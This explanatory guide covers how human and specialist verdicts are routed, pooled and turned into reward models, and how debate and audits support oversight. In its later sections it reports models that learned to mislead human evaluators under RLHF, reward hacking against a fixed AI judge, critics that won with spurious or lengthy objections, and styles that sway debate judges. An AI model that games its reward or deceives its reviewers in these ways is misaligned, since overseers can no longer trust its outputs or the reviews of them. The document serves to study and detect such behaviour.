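When a model is consistently wrong, asking it the same question many times produces false confidence. Saketos and colleagues had small Qwen models answer medical exam questions 20 times each. The larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. When fewer agreed, its accuracy hardly varied with how many did. Software that treated the share of agreeing answers as the model's true accuracy incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best method that learned from specialists' verdicts.

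Even a router that knows the true accuracy may accept these errors. In Saketos and colleagues' main tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a specialist's review, and 0.03 per round for each item waiting for review. Each round, one question arrives and the specialists have a 35% chance of finishing a review. With these penalties, an answer with more than about a 69% chance of being right is never worth sending to a specialist, so the best policy accepts all the unanimous answers, including the 21% that are wrong. If the penalty for a wrong answer were ten times as large, this limit could rise to about 97% when no items are waiting.

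### Overloaded specialists

In the two-stage review, the specialist receives 218 answers per batch. If each takes 20 minutes, that is about 73 hours of work. A specialist working 40 hours a week can read 120 answers, so if one batch arrives each week, the backlog grows by 98 answers a week.

The specialist's reading order then matters. By reading a random 120 of the 218, the specialist would find about 19 flaws. Starting with the 22 answers that both novices flagged, then reading 98 of those that only one flagged, the specialist would find about 22 or 23, because 57% of the first group are flawed and only 13% of the second. The organiser still has to decide whether to hold back the 98 answers left unread or release them with a warning, since releasing them without one would make the novices' flags pointless.

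Accurate routing can make overload worse, because routers often send most items to a small group of specialists (*Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, 2026). If one specialist is a point better than the rest at everything, a router based only on accuracy sends that person all the work. Alves and colleagues avoid this by limiting each person's workload, and the organiser can change the limit without retraining the software. Specialists' availability and skill also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a router that keeps adjusting to such changes, though only with three simulated specialists.

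### Items that span several fields

Routing by subject assumes that each item has one subject. A chatbot's advice on returning to work after a heart operation might include a medical claim about lifting and a legal claim about sick pay. If the advice goes only to a doctor, nobody qualified checks the legal claim. Partitioned supervision has a related problem because its formula assumes that exactly one option is right. If a patient's breathlessness comes from both heart failure and pneumonia, two specialists have good reason to say yes.

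The organiser can send such an item to both specialists and ask each to state which claims they checked. This costs $100 instead of $50 at the earlier prices. An objection from either should be enough to hold the answer back, because a majority vote or an average would let the doctor's approval offset the lawyer's objection on a point of law. Someone also has to check how the parts fit together. The doctor may approve eight weeks of rest and the lawyer may correctly describe a six-week limit on sick pay, without either noticing that the patient would have no income for the last two weeks.

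## Training a model on mixed verdicts

When verdicts become training data, a judge's mistake affects more than the item the judge saw. The reward model learns to score similar answers the same way, and the model in training then produces more such answers.

### How comparisons become scores

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. Developers usually fit the scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

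P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two options have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one. A gap of 1 raises the chance of preferring the higher-scored option to 73%, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. If a share p of the verdicts on a pair favour option A, the best-fitting gap for that pair is ln[p/(1 − p)].

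The formula does not include the judge's identity. Suppose novices make 80% of the comparisons on a technical subject and tend to choose plausible wrong answers, while specialists make the other 20%.

| Source of comparisons | Share of comparisons | Prefer the right answer | Score gap in favour of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices alone | 80% | 30% | −0.85 |
| Specialists alone | 20% | 90% | +2.20 |
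| Everyone pooled | 100% | 42% | −0.32 |

The pooled rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 90%, or 42%, so the reward model scores the wrong answer higher. The specialists would have to supply more than a third of the comparisons to reverse this. The organiser could also count each specialist comparison three times, which gives a gap of +0.23, whereas counting each one twice produces only a tie.

Even a small gap in scores can change the trained model's behaviour almost completely, because training pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a common form of penalty, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the higher-scoring one with odds of e^(gap/c) to 1, where c is the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.1, a gap of 0.32 produces odds of about 25 to 1, so the trained model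 gives the wrong answer 96% of the time, although the judges preferred it only 58% of the time.

Pooling distorts the scores even when the extra judges only guess. Suppose half the comparisons come from specialists, for whom A is 2 points better than B and B is 2 points better than C, and the other half come from people who guess at random. A then beats B in 69% of comparisons, and B beats C in 69%. A Bradley-Terry model that fits those two figures predicts that A beats C in 83% of comparisons, but A actually beats C in 74%.

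*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Shirali and colleagues that no single model of this kind can represent a mixture of different judges. It also notes that three well-known projects assumed a single judge, although the people involved disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

### Preference learning as a Borda count

A judge's expertise is hidden context if it affects verdicts but is missing from the training data. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning acts like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. The result can differ from what a majority would choose.

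Suppose three specialists and two novices compare three answers. The specialists rank the right answer first, a plausible wrong one second and a nonsensical one last. The novices find the right answer baffling, so they rank the plausible one first, the nonsensical one second and the right one last.

| Answer | Wins against the right one | Wins against the plausible one | Wins against the nonsense | Average |
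|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Plausible but wrong | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Nonsense | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the judges compare only the right answer and the plausible one, the right answer scores 0.41 higher. If the same judges, with the same preferences, compare all three pairs equally often, the plausible answer scores about 0.30 higher. This happens because the plausible answer always beats the nonsense answer, while the right answer loses to it 40% of the time. An organiser can therefore change the winner unintentionally by choosing which answers to compare. Testing the reward model on gold pairs, each with one right answer and its most tempting rival, would reveal the problem.

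As a remedy, Siththaranjan and his co-authors propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range is a sign that hidden differences affect the verdicts, and a reason to look at the answer more closely. But as Freedman and colleagues note, the method treats the judges as a population, so the organiser can't use it to decide which of them to ask.

### Choosing whom to ask

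Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied what happens when each judge is reliable on some comparisons and unreliable on others. They multiplied the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β that depends on both the judge and the comparison:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r_A − r_B)).

If A is 1 point better than B, a judge with a β of 2.2 prefers A 90% of the time, a judge with a β of 0.4 prefers A 60% of the time, and a judge with a β of 0 guesses. The training program doesn't have the judges' β values, so it has to estimate whose feedback is reliable on each comparison.

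They tested this with four simulated judges and two simulated control tasks, each with a maximum reward of 1,000. When the program picked a judge at random for each comparison, it earned an average reward of 396 for balancing a pole on a cart and 259 for making a two-legged figure walk. When it always asked the judge with the highest β, the average rose to 756 for balancing and 890 for walking. Each figure averages only five runs, and the balancing runs varied so much that the improvement there could be due to chance, but the improvement in walking is clear.

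Some comparisons were outside every judge's field because they paired behaviour from one judge's area with behaviour from another's. The equivalent mistake with people would be asking a doctor or a lawyer whether a good medical answer is better than a good legal one. Pairing similar behaviours avoided this problem but could produce uninformative comparisons, and on the balancing task it lowered the reward to 580.

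The experiment gave the program the judges' true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) also assumes known error rates, but it chooses the judge whose answer should teach the reward model most, who isn't always the most accurate. A perfectly reliable judge always prefers A to B if A is better, so the verdicts don't show how much better it is. A judge with a β of 0.5 prefers A 62% of the time if it is 1 point better and 82% of the time if it is 3 points better, so repeated verdicts also show the size of the gap.

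Freedman and colleagues built this into a program that decides at each step whether to act on what it knows or ask a judge, and which judge to ask. In their main test, it recommended conferences to a student and could ask three simulated professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. The program earned more reward when it chose the professor than when one was picked at random, and it learned the relevance scores more accurately. The paper also shows how to estimate β from preference data.

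Their example overstates how useful a noisy judge can be, though. One professor has a β of 0.01 and would prefer the better kind of paper 50.75% of the time if the gap were 3 points and 50.25% if it were 1 point. Telling those rates apart would take tens of thousands of answers. An organiser who needs to know how much better one answer is can ask a reliable judge for a graded rating instead.

A more serious limitation is that β is never negative in these experiments. Less expert judges are closer to guessing but never prefer the wrong answer more than half the time. The novices who were right 30% of the time would need a negative β, so these methods suit novices who are unsure better than novices who share a misconception.

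### Learning each judge's reliability during training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate the judges' reliability while they train the model itself. REALM doesn't use a reward model. It trains a language model directly on labels for multiple-choice questions and treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = β × P_model(label) + (1 − β)/K.

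Here K is the number of options and β is the judge's reliability, which now runs from 0 to 1. The method learns β from the labels and the judges' identities, without any gold questions.

Suppose there are four options and the model gives a 10% chance to the one the judge chose. In ordinary training, the label pulls the model towards that option at full strength. REALM reduces the pull to 78% if the judge's β is 0.9 and to 4% if β is 0.1. A surprising label therefore changes the model much more when it comes from a trusted judge.

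Ghiasvand and colleagues tested the method on four datasets labelled by real people. The table shows the accuracy of a 250-million-parameter model when several people had labelled each item.

| Dataset | All labels, equal weight | Majority label | Dawid and Skene's label | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks (2 options) | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| Toxic comments (3 options) | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
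| Film reviews (2 options) | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Emotions (7 options) | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

On toxic comments, training on the majority vote did worse than training on every label. REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points across 12 comparisons on the first three datasets. It made no difference on the emotions dataset, where trained raters were all about equally good. Its advantage was largest when each item had only one label, because voting and Dawid and Skene's method need several labels per item. With one label per item, REALM scored 92.4% on personal attacks, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

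The researchers built each training set from the people who agreed most and least with the gold answers, such as the top 150 and the bottom 150, and left out everyone in between, so real panels would probably gain less.

In simulations on five question-answering tests, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons. Ordinary training can amplify the errors of a bad majority. On a test with two answer options, one simulated judge was right 90% of the time and two were each right 10% of the time, so 37% of the labels were right. A model trained on these labels in the ordinary way was right 26% of the time. With REALM it was right 76% of the time, close to the 78% it reached with perfect labels.

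The paper calls the two bad judges "near-random", but with two options per question, they were reliably wrong. The labels alone are also consistent with those two judges being the specialists. REALM probably gave the most weight to the right judge because the language model already had some information about the answers. This would not help on a subject where the model makes the same mistake as the novices.

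Two-option questions, including the comparisons used for reward models, are also the hardest for REALM to interpret. In that simulation, it estimated the good judge's reliability at about 0.3, when the true value was 0.9. It still ranked the judges correctly, so its estimates are better for deciding whom to trust than for reporting a judge's accuracy. REALM also gives each judge a single score per task, so it misses differences in a judge's reliability across subjects within that task. The largest model Ghiasvand and colleagues tested had 780 million parameters, very small by current standards.

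### Keeping disagreement in the reward

All of these methods are designed to recover one right answer. When the remaining disagreement is legitimate, training with a single reward model teaches the model to always give the majority's preferred answer, even if the majority is narrow. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models instead. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for each pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of reward models that prefer A matches the share of judges who prefer A.

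Suppose 70% of judges prefer a brief reply and 30% prefer a warm one. A single reward model must rank one of the replies first, so its squared error is at least 0.3², or 0.09. Two models that rank the replies in opposite orders, weighted 70% and 30%, can match the split exactly. Matching the splits on thousands of other pairs with the same few models is harder. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error the organiser will accept.

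The training procedure adds one reward model at a time. It trains each new model mainly on the pairs whose splits the existing set fits worst, then sets all the weights again. On four datasets, in which the majority's average share ranged from 63% to 84%, sets of two to four models matched the splits better than any single ranking could. The gains tapered off after about six models. One of the four datasets used scores from AI models instead of people's votes.

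The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because a Bradley-Terry model can also represent a 70–30 split through the probability it produces for each pair. But a chatbot trained on its scores would still tend to give the brief reply nearly every time. A developer with several reward models can train a chatbot on each one, then let users choose between the chatbots, show several replies or pick one at random according to the weights.

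The procedure needs several votes on each pair but not the judges' identities, so it can't distinguish a minority taste from a specialist's correction. In the example with 80% novices, a perfectly calibrated set would give 58% of the weight to models that rank the wrong answer higher. Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models whose rankings differ unusually often from the judges', but this might remove the model that reflects the specialists' views. An organiser therefore has to settle the factual questions before trying to preserve disagreement.

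### Why training changes the problem

A panel's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will perform once a model is trained on its verdicts. Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers. Judges score right answers 8 out of 10 and ordinary wrong answers 3. One answer in 100 is wrong in a way that every judge misses, and it scores 9. The panel misjudges only 1% of the model's output. But if the developer generates several answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, a missed wrong answer is kept whenever one appears. As the number of answers per question grows, these errors quickly become a larger share of the answers kept, and eventually the majority.

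| Answers generated | Chance that the best-scoring one exploits the blind spot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Rare mistakes that all the judges share can therefore matter more than frequent mistakes that lower an answer's score.

Even if the model doesn't learn to exploit reviewers' blind spots, training makes the remaining flaws harder to find. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 90 obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Their overall sensitivity is 82%. If training removes the flaws they catch, nine obvious flaws and nine subtle ones remain, and the same reviewers would catch half of them. After another round, about one obvious flaw and eight subtle ones remain, and sensitivity falls to 18%.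 The model has improved greatly, from 100 flaws to nine, but the review now provides much less evidence about whether an output is sound.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A gold set based on people's past mistakes would not contain such mistakes, so the organiser needs to add flaws found in real AI output.

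In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions and write programs. With an imperfect reward, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when they were wrong, so approval could rise without any gain in correctness. When the researchers instead rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training did not improve the explanations, which evaluators often found unconvincing.

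### How far style moves a verdict

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured how much presentation affects people who judge debates. The study used 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI debater accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used one of four rhetorical styles designed to appeal to known biases. Each of 369 people read one debate and said who they thought the culprit was.

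The styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The separate estimates ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was reliable alone. About 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate identified which side was using the style. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other readers. Noticing the style may have protected them, though careful readers might also have chosen better for other reasons.

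A shift of this size could affect training. If two debaters are otherwise evenly matched, the style raises the chance of winning for the one who uses it to 58.6%. This corresponds to a score gap of 0.35, about as large as the gap that pooling produced in the first example. Adding judges strengthens this effect. If nine judges each favour that debater 58.6% of the time and vote independently, their majority favours that debater 70% of the time.

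The size of the effect in ordinary debates is uncertain. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so the styles may have been unusually effective. But the researchers also told the debaters which style to use, and a model trained for many rounds against one panel might find something that works better. The study did not test this.

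People were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% compared with 41%). Speaking order could explain this, but each story used only one order. The honest side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier. Organisers can avoid this problem by showing each debate in both orders to different judges.

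### Varied panels, fresh judges and specialist audits

A varied panel helps if at least one member doesn't share the blind spot and the combining rule lets that person's verdict change the outcome. In the example with scores out of 10, suppose four judges give the flawed answer a 9 and the fifth gives it a 2. Its average falls to 7.6, below the 8 that right answers receive, so training no longer favours it. A specialist's veto would also protect against this blind spot. But if the judges only say which answer is better, the flawed one still wins the majority vote by four to one, and a reward model fitted to the votes scores it 1.39 higher.

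A panel with varied backgrounds still needs someone who knows the subject. In tests by Carro and colleagues, diverse AI panels benefited from discussion and uniform ones didn't, but judges whose backgrounds look very different can still make correlated errors.

Keeping some judges out of training helps show whether the model has learned the preferences of particular people. If the training panel approves 90% of its answers and a similar group of fresh judges approves 80%, it probably has. Detecting a difference that large takes about 200 answers per group. The organiser can then rotate new people into the panel, but they can no longer serve as fresh judges once their verdicts affect training. If both groups approve 90%, the model may be good, or it may be exploiting a mistake that both groups make.

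Only a check against the truth, or the best available substitute, can distinguish between those two explanations. A specialist can audit a random sample of the answers that the panel approved, without seeing the panel's scores. At $50 each, 200 checks cost $10,000 for each version of the model. The organiser should report the specialist's results by subject, because an overall average can hide a blind spot in one subject. Specialists also have blind spots, so the organiser should also settle some audits by experiment or by running the code.

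### Training with a debate

Debate training gives the judge an opponent's criticism of each answer before the judge scores it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using an AI judge in place of the human panel. Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge did not change during training.

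In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and argued against it. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured the solution, the model received a reward of 0.75 for its solution and 0.25 as critic. A third version rewarded correct answers directly. In the other two, the researchers used the right answers only to measure the results.

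| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers, though this amounts to only two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak with debate, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth, whereas with the judge alone accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising. This difference matters more than the two-point gain because a developer who can't measure accuracy doesn't know when to stop training.

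These measurements came from problems the model hadn't trained on, so testing a model on fresh questions won't reveal reward hacking if the same judge scores the answers. In another experiment, the judge saw two solutions side by side, similar to the comparisons used to train most reward models, and reward hacking began sooner than in the baseline.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing most of its reasoning, debate was less effective, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. The extra reply made no difference with their standard judge. Longer debates may therefore help more when the judges are novices, if people respond as the AI judge did.

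In early runs, the critic wrote much longer critiques over time and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers fixed this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because only attacks earned a reward. Kenton and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

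Debates about a legal strategy or a safety assessment may go differently from debates about mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A human panel could also respond differently from an AI judge. For now, the results support trying debate alongside specialist audits, with limits on the critic and regular checks of both the critiques and the solutions.

### Debates that tolerate wrong human answers

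Geoffrey Irving's AISI post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests letting the debater attacking a claim overwrite a small share ε of the human answers. To enforce this limit, the organiser would save a copy of the attacker before the debate and test it on a random sample of questions, asking whether it would reject the human answer to each. If ε is 1%, the copy should reject about 100 or fewer out of 10,000. During the debate, the attacker can overwrite only answers that the copy rejects, so it can't decide partway through to reject an answer because changing it would help its case.

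Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that experiments can't establish ε when many of the questions have no known answers. Checking 300 human answers and finding no errors would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, but someone has to know the right answers to those 300 questions.

The allowance may also be too large even if the organiser knows ε. If a claim depends on 12 answers about an obscure subject, and those are a tiny fraction of all questions, the attacker can overwrite all 12. A true claim would then lose unless another line of argument supported it.

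Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could check some answers and so help estimate ε. Alternatively, he suggested raising ε until debates stop making useful progress, then lowering it slightly, though he admitted that this sets ε by what is practical instead of what is safe. The proposal is still theoretical, so an organiser can't yet use it in place of measuring judges.

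### What to monitor during training

The main warning sign is that the panel's approval rises while the specialists' audit scores fall. The invented figures below show how three measurements can locate a problem. For each version of the model, the training panel, fresh judges and specialists rate random samples of its answers.

| Version of the model | Training panel approves | Fresh judges approve | Specialists find correct |
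|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| 2 | 80% | 79% | 77% |
| 3 | 89% | 80% | 78% |
| 4 | 94% | 90% | 66% |

Between versions 1 and 2, all three figures rise, so training is working. In version 3, only the training panel's approval rises much, so the model has probably learned what those judges like. In version 4, the fresh judges' approval rises too, but the specialists find more errors. The model has learned to exploit a weakness that the training panel and the fresh judges share, so recruiting more people like them would not help.

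The organiser should stop training, go back to version 2 or 3, and read the answers that the panel approved and the specialists rejected. If these come mostly from one subject, specialists can take over the comparisons in that subject. With 200 audited answers per version, the drop from 78% to 66% is unlikely to be due to chance, but a drop of three or four points could easily be. Using the same questions to audit every version makes smaller changes easier to detect.

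Shorter reviews can be an earlier sign of trouble and are easier to measure. As Kenton and colleagues' baseline model learned to win the judge's approval, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Human judges may likewise spend less time on answers that look increasingly polished. But they might also get faster with practice, so a fall in reviewing time is only a reason to bring the next audit forward.

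The organiser should keep some audit questions out of training permanently. If the developer trains the reward model on every error the specialists find, the next version will tend to avoid those errors and keep the ones the specialists missed. The audit score would then rise for the same reason the panel's approval did.
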